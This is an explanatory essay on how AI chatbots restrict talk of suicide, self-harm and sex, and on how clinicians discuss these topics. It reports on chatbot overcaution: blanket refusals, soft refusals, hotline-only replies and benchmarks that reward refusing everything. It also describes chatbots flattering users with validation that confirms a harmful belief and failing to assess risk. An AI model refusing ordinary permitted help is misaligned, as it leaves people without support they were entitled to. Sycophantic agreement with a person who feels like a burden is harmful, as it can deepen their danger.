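# Blanket content restrictions on AI chatbots and the needs of therapeutic conversation

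## How chatbots restrict content, and who brings distress to them

A content restriction on an AI chatbot is a rule that limits what the chatbot may say about a subject. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, restrict talk of suicide, self-harm, sex and violence because a chatbot that gives instructions or encouragement can contribute to harm. But psychotherapists treat people by talking about these same subjects, so the restrictions can also block useful conversations with people who may be in distress.

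A blanket restriction applies whenever a subject comes up, whoever is asking and for whatever purpose. Under a context-sensitive policy, the chatbot's response depends on what the person asks for, who they are, which product they are using and how much risk the conversation shows. For example, "Never discuss suicide" is a blanket restriction, whereas "Never give instructions for suicide" depends on the request and leaves the rest of the subject open.

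### Four replies to one disclosure

Suppose someone types into a chatbot, "Sometimes I think everyone would be better off without me." This is a disclosure of the person's own thoughts and contains no request for instructions. It may indicate suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's life, which range from a passing wish to be dead to a formed plan. The message alone does not show where in that range the person is.

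A chatbot gives a hard refusal when it openly says it will not respond. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025), an essay on the harm such replies might do, cites "I can't continue this conversation" as typical wording. A soft refusal is harder to spot because the conversation seems to continue, but without addressing the thought the person raised. For example, the chatbot might say it is sorry to hear about the bad night, then suggest a walk and an earlier bedtime.

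A referral points the person to a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust. A reply that contains only a referral works much like a refusal, except that it tells the person where else to find help. But a chatbot can also make a referral and continue the conversation. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), researchers had chatbots recommend outside help and then turned the recommendation down, up to ten times. The chatbots offered to continue the conversation in somewhat more than half of cases.

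The fourth kind of reply, a safe completion, withholds the dangerous part of an answer and gives the rest. The late-night writer has asked for nothing dangerous, so the chatbot has nothing to withhold and could ask how long the person has had these thoughts and whether they feel safe tonight. If the next message asked for instructions, the chatbot would decline to give them and keep talking with the person about what led them to ask.

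Researchers differ on where refusal ends and safe completion begins. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced the term, presents safe completion as an alternative to refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal as any failure, open or implicit, to engage with a request in a way that meets the person's expectations in context. This definition includes safe-completion-style replies that move the conversation to another topic. A developer can therefore record a reply as a success when the person who receives it considers it a refusal, which matters when a company reports that its chatbot rarely refuses.

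### Where a restriction acts

Restrictions can affect how a chatbot answers the late-night message at several points, the earliest of which is the model's training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company decides what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show that this approach was brittle by giving o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way, two requests for the same hazardous technical information. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, to answer harmless requests directly, to give a safe completion where policy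 restricts the content without forbidding it, and to refuse with a short reason and some alternatives where no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

Chatbots can also be restricted through the system prompt, a set of instructions they receive before the user's first message. These instructions may come from the model's developer or from a deployer, meaning a business or institution that builds a product on someone else's model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules, which can vary with the product or the user's age, come next, followed by the deployer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and even hints from context can override them. A deployer can therefore tighten restrictions more freely than it can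 loosen them. A shop can tell its customer-service chatbot to discuss only orders and returns, in which case our writer would get no help from it, but a counselling service cannot switch off a root rule. OpenAI lets deployers add restrictions because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors.

A classifier, usually a small separate model that labels messages by subject or risk, may also scan the conversation, and the consequences of a label vary widely. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a suicide and self-harm classifier to decide when to display a banner with sources of help. It scans for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction centred on suicide, and Anthropic's published protocol notes that a user asking how to help someone else in distress can also trigger it. The trigger is close to blanket, but the consequence is mild because the banner does not restrict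 what Claude may say. OpenAI scans prompts, replies and uploads for possible breaches of its usage policies, and a flag can lead to a warning or stop the model from responding.

ChatGPT can also send the message to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that a router would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, later described the switch as covering "sensitive or emotional topics" more generally. The Decoder reported that it worked one message at a time and that users could find out about it only by asking. By October of that year, OpenAI (2025) was sending parts of conversations that showed distress to the faster GPT-5 Instant when the user had not chosen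 a reasoning model. Switching models doesn't itself forbid anything, but if the second model is stricter, the person may notice a change of manner halfway through a conversation without knowing why.

Earlier messages can also change the reply. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to use "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote in previous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as temporary and limited to serious safety concerns. Two people could send the same sentence and get different answers because one had written something more alarming the week before.

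The product may add a crisis message alongside the chatbot's reply. Claude's banner lists helplines for the user's region, and Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments when thoughts of suicide or self-harm come up. ChatGPT has a similar "Help is available" message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and trained reviewers aim to review the case in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief alert with no transcript.

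The last and bluntest measure is to close the conversation or the account. Claude can end a chat, but ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being* reports that Anthropic intends this for rare, extreme cases and developed it out of concern for the model's possible welfare rather than for users in distress. OpenAI bans accounts for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. Users are more likely to lose an account because of their age. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, so a sixteen-year-old who mentioned their age while describing their bad nights could lose access.

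### Two ways to be wrong

A restriction can fail by allowing an answer that the chatbot should have withheld, such as instructions for self-harm. It can also fail by blocking a message that was safe and appropriate to answer, which is called over-refusal. A more cautious chatbot usually makes the first error less often but over-refuses more often.

If a test contains only requests for dangerous instructions and rewards each refusal, a chatbot that refuses every message will get a perfect score. Making a chatbot more likely to refuse could never lower its score, so a developer who used the test to choose between versions of a model would tend to pick the one that refuses more. A better test would include messages that deserve an answer and count refusals of those as errors. Tang and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks mostly measure whether a system correctly refuses certain requests,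 usually one message at a time. A single-message test would also miss a soft refusal that comes twenty messages into a conversation.

Anthropic does count both errors. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk and refused 0.075% of benign ones. That low refusal rate comes from requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, which are closer to a student's question than to our late-night sentence. Anthropic puts indirect expressions of distress, like that sentence, in a separate, ambiguous group.

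The same problem arises in training, where the reward takes the place of the test score. Yuan and colleagues give each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward at *r* = *h* × *s*. A curt refusal with perfect safety and a helpfulness of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1, while an equally safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.8 gets 0.8. A helpful reply that seriously breaks the policy gets 0 because its safety score is 0. If the developer had rewarded safety alone, the curt refusal and the helpful safe reply would both have received 1. The formula still depends on how *h* is judged. OpenAI counts indirect help, including constructive alternatives and well-reasoned refusals, so if the grading model rates bare referrals highly, training will produce them.

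Experts do not always agree on which replies are errors. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so clinicians would also disagree about whether some refusals are excessive or properly cautious.

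### How many people write such messages

The most widely quoted figures are OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT, from the same October 2025 announcement. The table lists them with the number of people they imply. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* based its head counts on about 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI did not publish new rates with that total, so the last column uses the October 2025 rates, on the assumption that they had not changed.

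| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

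To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and estimated how often such signs appear in real ChatGPT traffic. Detection is hard because these conversations are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of the messages with suicidal signs and wrongly flags 1% of all the others. Out of a million messages, 500 would contain such signs at OpenAI's rate, and the detector would find 450 of them. It would also flag 9,995 harmless messages, so only about one flag in 23 would be right. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases, and accepts some false alarms in order to find enough of the real cases. A small change in the error rate can also change the estimate a great deal. In this example, a product that answered every flag with a hard refusal would refuse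 more than twenty harmless messages for each one it had correctly flagged.

The first row of the table also mixes two measures. The share of users counts only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation. Our late-night writer might well be counted in the second figure but not the first, so 0.15% is a poor estimate of how many people mention such thoughts at all. The categories overlap, so adding the rows together would count some people twice. A flag is an interpretation of someone's text, not a diagnosis. OpenAI gave no margin of error, warned that the estimates might change materially, and said that later measurements might not be comparable.

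Surveys capture a much larger and mostly calmer group. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). A poll from about the same time by the health research organisation KFF, described by the survey firm SSRS, found that 16% of 1,343 adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. That question is broader, since someone who looked up the side effects of an antidepressant could have answered yes. Together with OpenAI's figures, the surveys suggest that most people who bring their feelings to a chatbot are nowhere near an emergency, but a blanket restriction would treat them as if they were.

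### General chatbots and chatbots built for support

ChatGPT and Claude are general chatbots, which people use for recipes and computer code as well as for personal troubles. A chatbot built for mental health support may well run on the same model as a general chatbot, but its deployer can write its instructions for that purpose and tell people beforehand what it will and will not discuss.

Developers of general chatbots tend to disclaim the therapeutic role. Anthropic states in its protocol that Claude is no substitute for clinical care and that the company did not design it as a therapist. Some people use general chatbots as therapists anyway. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, and 23 of them named psychotherapy as one of their uses. Because the sample is small and the researchers recruited people for this kind of use, the survey cannot show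 how common it is.

Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with sensitive topics that teenagers raise. It concluded that a multi-use assistant cannot reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere for help, and it advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. This verdict concerns teenagers using a product meant for adults, but the difficulty applies more widely. Someone who opens a mental health app has already indicated something about what they want, whereas someone using a general chatbot may mention that everyone would be better off without them halfway through a request for help with a cover letter. The chatbot then has to work out what kind of conversation it is in.

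## How clinicians discuss suicide and self-harm without endorsing them

A clinician who hears "everyone would be better off without me" has to work out what kind of conversation it is, mostly by asking. Clinicians can ask because they distinguish talking about suicide or self-harm from endorsing it. They discuss the thought openly and accept the feeling behind it, without approving of the act or helping the person carry it out.

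This is easy to confuse with other responses. Agreement accepts the belief as well as the feeling, for instance by telling our late-night writer that the family might indeed find life easier. Reassurance ("I'm sure everybody loves you") rejects the belief before anyone has found out where it came from, which can end the conversation just as changing the subject can. Neutral information, such as how common suicidal thoughts are, may be accurate and welcome but doesn't respond to this person. Assistance makes the act easier, even when it comes with strong disapproval.

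The distinction between accepting a feeling and approving an action is central to dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), developed by the psychologist Marsha Linehan. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, count DBT among the treatments with the most rigorous evidence for reducing suicide attempts and self-injury. In DBT, validating a feeling means telling the person that it makes sense given what they are going through. A clinician can say "It makes sense that you want this pain to stop" without saying that it makes sense for the person to end their life. A clinician can also validate a feeling and still disagree with the patient. In the primer's example, the clinician acknowledges that the patient feels like a burden and then asks, "can we look at the evidence for that together?"

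### Does asking plant the idea?

Many people, including some doctors, fear that asking someone about suicide will put the thought in their head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors, 23% of whom would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients because they worried about encouraging such thoughts. The fear persists among some health professionals who treat cancer patients, several of whom expressed it in interviews for *Practitioners' perspective*.

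None of the 13 papers from 2001 to 2013 that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed reported a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation after people answered questions about it. In one experiment, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and gave another 1,170 a questionnaire without sensitive questions. Two days later, the students who had answered the suicide questions were less distressed than the others. But individual responses can vary even when the average doesn't change. In a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, participants rated their suicidal feelings before and after each assessment. The ratings rose in 16.4% of 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%.

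Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce ideation. The evidence for this is weaker because several of the 13 papers tested telephone counselling or follow-up calls. Participants in those studies received help along with the questions, so their improvement doesn't show the effect of asking alone.

Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) pooled the results of 18 studies in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*. They found that suicidal ideation fell slightly after people were exposed to suicide-related questions or material (*g* = −0.13, about an eighth of a standard deviation), and that the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* breaks these results down by study design. The fall in ideation came from studies that measured the same people before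 and after exposure, and such scores can fall for many reasons. Studies with a control group found that exposure made no difference to ideation (7,398 people), but they did find fewer suicide attempts (5,261 people). Blades and colleagues also report that adolescents improved nearly twice as much as adults, but that result rests on 89 adolescents in a single sample.

Two other meta-analyses also found no significant harm. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They want more good trials before the question is considered settled. All these reviewers searched the same small literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than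 three independent confirmations would be.

Newer work extends the finding to children. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study of 192 children with an average age of ten. For a year, those with a history of suicidal thoughts answered questions about such thoughts weekly, and the rest did so monthly. More frequent questions did not predict more suicidal thoughts, although the researchers said they were wary of claiming there was no risk at all. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, however, some adults at especially high risk said that repeated survey questions had intensified or even triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it had led to planning or suicidal behaviour.

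Asking directly about suicide appears safe for most people, at least when a researcher or clinician asks with safeguards in place. Ethics committees had approved every study that Blades and colleagues pooled, and none of the questions came from a chatbot. The Mental Elf also lists the effect of discussing methods as an open question. The evidence therefore supports asking people about their thoughts, but it does not support giving them details of how to act on those thoughts.

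### From the first question to the safety plan

Orygen's *Suicidal Ideation Mythbuster*, guidance for professionals who work with young people, recommends asking directly about suicide. People often don't volunteer suicidal thoughts, so clinicians can't rely on them to raise the subject. A clinician might ask our late-night writer, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The wording is deliberately plain because a vague question, such as "You're not thinking of doing anything silly?", encourages the person to say no.

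If the answer is yes, the questions become more specific:

- **Ideation:** how often the thoughts come, how strong they are, and whether the person wishes to be dead or is thinking of ending their life.
- **Plan:** whether the person has worked out what they would do, and when.
- **Intent:** whether they expect to act on the thoughts, and what has stopped them so far.
- **Means:** whether they have access to what they would use.
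- **History:** whether they have attempted suicide or injured themselves before. Saltz and Leibowicz call past behaviour the strongest predictor.

Our writer might answer that they would never do anything and just feel useless tonight, or that they have chosen a day. Many American clinicians structure their questions about suicide with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them shared terms for severity. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation, so an early answer may soon be out of date.

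A person who cannot stay safe even briefly needs emergency care. For others, the next step is often a written safety plan. Stanley and Brown (*Safety Planning Intervention*, 2012) designed the plan for emergency departments, where staff usually assessed suicidal patients and then referred them elsewhere. But between 11% and 50% of people who had attempted suicide refused outpatient treatment or soon dropped out.

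Making the plan takes about 20 to 45 minutes. The patient first describes the recent crisis, which helps to identify its warning signs, and the two then write the plan in the patient's own words. Stanley and Brown illustrate it with a 28-year-old father who had attempted suicide after losing his grandfather and his job. His plan had six parts:

1. Warning signs: feeling worthless and hopeless, urges to drink, and intense arguments with his girlfriend.
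2. Things he could do alone: play the guitar, watch sport or work out.
3. People and places that could distract him, without his having to mention suicide: a cousin, a coffee shop, an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting.
4. People he could tell about the crisis and ask for help: his mother and his Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor.
5. Professionals and services: his psychiatrist, the local hospital and a crisis line.
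6. Changes that would make his home safer.

Some chatbot replies contain only a crisis line, which comes near the end of this list. The plan is also hard to prepare without the patient. Stanley and Brown think a list of coping strategies written by the clinician alone is unlikely to help, because a distraction that works for one person may do nothing for another. *Safety Plan 2017* (2021), a set of clinical instructions based on their manual for veterans, tells clinicians to fill in a paper form with the patient and not to use the computer until the session is over.

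The sixth part, means safety, puts time and distance between a person and anything they might use to hurt themselves. It works largely because suicidal thoughts tend to subside. Clinicians raise it after the coping steps, since patients who can see other options may be more willing to discuss it. The clinician and patient then agree on what will change, for how long, and who will help. Stanley and Brown advise that someone else take charge of removing the most dangerous means, so that the patient doesn't have to handle them.

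In the best-known test of the plan, in 2018, Stanley, Brown and their colleagues compared emergency patients who received a safety plan and follow-up calls with patients who received usual care. The first group had about 45% less suicidal behaviour over six months. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* adds that their odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment doubled. The article calls the study a randomised trial, but the study compared hospitals that used the plan with hospitals that did not, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

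Trials of similar packages also found benefits. Brown University (2017) reported that screening, safety planning and follow-up calls lowered the relative risk of a new attempt by 20% among nearly 1,400 suicidal patients in eight emergency departments. Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, randomised 800 people at risk of suicide in two American jails and followed the 655 who were released. Over the next year, those given a safety plan and calls had 1.82 suicide events per person (attempts, preparations or related hospital stays), 42% fewer than the 3.11 among those given standard care.

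In the jail trial, about 45% of the safety-plan group had no suicide events, compared with about 47% of the comparison group. The clearest difference was in the share of people with ten or more events, which was 3.5% in the safety-plan group and 8.6% in the comparison group. The trial found no clear change in how long or how severely people thought about suicide. The plan seems to have helped people act on their suicidal thoughts less often, which is a reasonable aim for a conversation that cannot make those thoughts go away.

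Because these studies tested plans together with follow-up calls, they don't show how much a plan achieves on its own. In *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025) found five studies of safety planning alone in young people, which together showed no reduction in suicidal thoughts, behaviour or attempts. The studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, so safety planning may still have a benefit, but we can't assume that a chatbot makes a teenager safer by helping them fill in a plan.

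### Risk scores and promises

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, tells clinicians not to use a score based on the answers to these questions to decide who gets help. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* reports that NICE rejects both risk scales and ratings of low, medium or high risk as ways to predict suicide or to decide who should receive treatment.

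Suicide risk scores both overestimate and underestimate risk. According to *Improving the management of self-harm in primary care*, only about 6% of patients whom such tools rate as high-risk go on to die by suicide. One analysis of psychiatric inpatients estimated that about 60% of those who died by suicide in the year after discharge would have been in a lower-risk group.

Not everyone accepts the guidance. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* notes that the underlying evidence review included only two studies of prediction models. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, which presents a newer tool, argues that most health systems cannot offer eight to twelve sessions of therapy to everyone who self-harms, so they must choose who gets it. This is a serious argument, but it applies less to a chatbot, which can ask everyone follow-up questions.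 A developer still needs some threshold for alerting another person.

NICE recommends a psychosocial assessment for everyone who has self-harmed, covering what happened, what the person needs and what strengths they have. Questions about plan and intent remain useful in this assessment because the answers help clinicians decide what to do immediately, even if they cannot predict what will happen over the next year.

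Clinicians have also largely given up the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide. Stanley and Brown found no randomised trial of such contracts and no good evidence that they work. In HCPLive's *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement*, Barbara Stanley said that with such a contract "the only person that is giving, in a certain sense, is the patient". A contract can also make assessment harder, since patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone is honest about suicide could likewise teach people to hide these thoughts.

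### Self-injury without suicidal intent

Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting one's own body without intending to die. People may do it to relieve unbearable emotion or to show distress they can't put into words. A clinician who treats every disclosure of self-injury as a suicide attempt will misunderstand many of these people. But self-injury raises the risk of later suicide, so the clinician still asks about suicidal thoughts. Family doctors disagree about how closely self-harm and suicide are related. In *GPs' perspectives regarding suicide prevention*, some described them as separate, while others found it hard to tell whether more frequent self-harm was a way of coping or a sign of growing danger.

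DBT therapists validate the need that self-injury meets and look for another way to meet it. If self-injury relieves panic, they may teach paced breathing, intense exercise or muscle relaxation. A therapist can tell someone that wanting relief makes sense and still want them to stop. The treatment does not include punishment. *New guidance for self-harm* reports that services used to shame patients or withhold care in the belief that they were seeking attention, and that some patients still report such treatment, which NICE rules out.

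Clinicians disagree about harm reduction, which means helping someone who cannot yet stop self-harming to injure themselves less severely. Supporters argue that demanding immediate abstinence drives people away from care and takes away a coping strategy before they have another. Opponents worry that such advice looks like permission, that no form of self-injury is reliably safe, and that a clinician may share responsibility for any harm that follows. NICE's 2011 guidance allowed clinicians to consider harm reduction when stopping was unrealistic in the short term, as part of a wider plan of care.

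The dispute affects how people judge chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American support service Crisis Text Line, describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and judged 44% of the chatbot's responses harmful. They counted tips for self-harming more safely as harmful, along with far more dangerous material such as a suicide plan. A supporter of harm reduction might object to grouping these together, but the clinical case for harm reduction depends on an assessment, a continuing relationship and someone who can check the injury. A general chatbot talking to an unknown child has none of these, so withholding such tips is the sounder default even for someone who accepts harm reduction in a clinic.

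### What clinicians withhold

Clinicians ask about means of suicide or self-harm to make the patient safer, and they don't supply means or information about them. If a patient asks which method would work, the clinician declines to answer and asks what has happened to prompt the question. Clinicians also don't agree that the patient's death would be a relief to others. They cannot promise complete secrecy, because they have a duty to break confidentiality when someone is in imminent danger.

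Safe messaging guidelines describe some of the ways to discuss suicide without endorsing it. The best known are for journalists, such as the media guidelines from Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis line. They advise reporters to leave out details of methods, to avoid presenting suicide as a solution or blaming it on a single cause, and to tell readers where to find help. A newspaper that follows them can still report a death, describe the grief that followed and interview someone who survived a crisis.

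Media guidelines on suicide are strict about detail because journalists cannot know who is reading. Therapists know their patients but still withhold instructions. A chatbot conversation is as private as therapy, but the developer may know as little about the user as a journalist knows about a reader. Both practices support withholding details about methods, but neither gives a reason to refuse the rest of the conversation.

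### Answering the late-night message

Suppose a user writes, "Sometimes I think everyone would be better off without me," and the chatbot replies only, "I can't continue this conversation." The reply gives no dangerous information, but it ends the conversation without establishing whether the user is safe. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful. A later section covers how people experience such replies.

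A hotline-only reply might read, "If you are struggling, please contact a crisis line," followed by a number. For someone in immediate danger, that could be the most important sentence in the conversation. But the chatbot hasn't found out whether the person is in immediate danger, and it leaves the next step entirely to them. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the call will lead to involuntary hospital treatment. Zuromski and colleagues call a referral the bare minimum, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a number to call is not a safety plan.

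Validating everything a suicidal person says can confirm the belief that makes their feelings dangerous. The reply "That makes so much sense. You've been a burden for a long time, and you're tired of it" sounds kind, but it accepts the person's feeling and also agrees that they are a burden. One influential theory of suicide treats the sense of being a burden as a cause of the wish to die. Chatbots may be poor at recognizing this mistake. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal patients and consistently overrated warm replies that experts considered inappropriate.

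A clinician might respond, "It sounds exhausting to feel that you weigh on everyone. When you think they'd be better off without you, are you thinking about killing yourself?" By saying "to feel that," the clinician acknowledges the exhaustion without agreeing that the writer is a burden. The question lets the writer say plainly what they had hinted at. If the writer says no, the conversation can turn to what happened today and who might be good company tomorrow. If the writer says yes, the clinician asks about plan, intent, means and history. The clinician also brings up the crisis line, gives a reason for calling and offers to help think through what to say.

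This last reply is the most demanding for a chatbot, because whoever asks the question has to be able to deal with the answer. Asking about suicide is the easiest part of the clinician's work, and a developer who trained a chatbot only to ask would leave it unprepared to respond well to a yes.

### What a chatbot can take over

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, tested how closely chatbots matched clinical practice. They wrote two scripts, one about a relationship and one in which a depressed, socially anxious person became suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to each message. The researchers gave chatbots the same messages and counted the techniques in each set of replies. The therapists then read and commented on conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which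 chatbot was which.

| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the person to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists praised the chatbots for empathy and for reflecting feelings back, but complained that they gave advice before understanding the problem. They also noticed that the chatbots were directive at the wrong times. Therapists usually let people reach their own conclusions, but become directive when someone is in danger, asking bluntly about plans and means. The chatbots told people what to do about their relationships, then became tentative in the crisis and failed to assess the risk. Only three of the seven chatbots the researchers tried gave a specific emergency number.

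Those chatbots date from May 2024, and Zuromski and colleagues report that newer models respond much better to explicit statements about suicide but still miss indirect ones. The scripts were also fixed, so a good question could not draw out a better answer. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often current chatbots fail. It still usefully describes what therapists look for, most of which would be missed by counting empathetic phrases and hotline numbers.

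Professional bodies have focused on what chatbots claim to be. The American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about chatbots that present themselves as therapists. Its November 2025 health advisory told the public not to substitute chatbots and wellness apps for a qualified professional. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026), a guide by hospital psychiatrists for primary-care providers, warns that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its quality.

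None of this requires chatbots to avoid discussing suicide. Some therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study thought a chatbot could be a helpful listener if it was open about its limits. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots might act as "gatekeepers". The term refers to ordinary people who learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Gatekeepers do not need a clinical licence and are not expected to provide treatment. A chatbot in this role could ask directly about suicide, help someone think of reasons for living, or help them work out what to say to a friend.

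The responsibility that comes with treatment is much harder to transfer to a chatbot. Clinicians have a legal duty of care, can often see a patient's history, and can hand the patient over to a colleague in person. Saltz and Leibowicz found no major developer that connected users at risk of self-harm directly to human support, and ChatGPT's Trusted Contact alert fills only part of that gap. One of the therapists said that when a suicidal person agrees to go to hospital, the therapist should not take them at their word, but should make the call with them and stay on the line until they have reached help.

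## Sexual content: health questions, trauma and unwanted desires

Clinicians distinguish between discussing something and endorsing it, and that distinction applies to sex as well as to suicide, but "sexual content" covers a wider mix of material. Suppose five people write to a chatbot. One wants an erotic story. Another asks why sex has hurt since she had a baby. A third describes being raped at a party and asks whether it still counts as rape if they froze. A fourth, a married man, keeps thinking about other men and wonders whether he is gay. The fifth is frightened by what arouses them and wants the arousal to stop.

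All five messages are about sex, but only the first asks for sexual material. A blanket restriction would block them all. ChatGPT's rules are looser. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), it can discuss sex education, relationships and health, but may refuse sexually explicit requests. Deciding what counts as explicit is still a problem, since a doctor and a writer of erotica use many of the same words.

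### How clinicians decide how far to go

In the 1970s the psychologist Jack Annon proposed a model for deciding how deeply to get involved in a patient's sexual concerns. Its name, PLISSIT, stands for four levels: permission, limited information, specific suggestions and intensive therapy. Each level requires more training than the one before, and Annon expected fewer patients to need it. A nurse might work at the first two levels and refer patients who need more help.

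The table applies the model to the woman whose pain began after childbirth. It compares a filter that blocks the whole subject with one that blocks only explicit descriptions of sex.

| Level | What the clinician might do | Filter on the subject | Filter on explicit detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Say that many new parents have this problem and that she can talk about it | Blocks | Allows |
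| Limited information | Explain that breastfeeding lowers oestrogen, which can cause dryness and pain | Blocks | Usually allows, but may react to anatomical terms |
| Specific suggestions | Take a history, then suggest a lubricant, a pause from penetration or a touching exercise for the couple | Blocks | May block, because the advice describes sexual acts |
| Intensive therapy | Treat a long-standing problem, or refer her to a specialist who can | Blocks, perhaps including the referral | Allows the referral, but may block a detailed account of the problem |

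A filter on the subject removes even permission, the level that takes the least skill to give and that the most people need. The wording of a refusal can make this worse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 models mostly gave moral reasons for refusing harmful requests. A similar reply to a health question would tell the woman that she was wrong to ask. Permission also matters throughout the conversation, and Ex-PLISSIT, a later revision of the PLISSIT model, makes it part of every level.

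A filter on explicit detail causes most trouble at PLISSIT's third level, specific suggestions. PLISSIT also calls for caution here, because the right advice depends on the patient's history. A clinician first asks when the problem began, what the patient thinks is causing it and what she has already tried. Pain after childbirth, for example, might need an examination, and advice about positions would then be useless however it was worded. A general chatbot could therefore offer the first two levels to almost anyone, attempt the third only after asking questions, and refer people for the fourth.

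The married man may need only the first two levels. A clinician could tell him that attraction, behaviour and identity don't always match, and that he doesn't have to choose a label for himself tonight. None of this is explicit, so only a filter that blocks sexuality as a topic would stop it.

### The few audits of sexual health refusals

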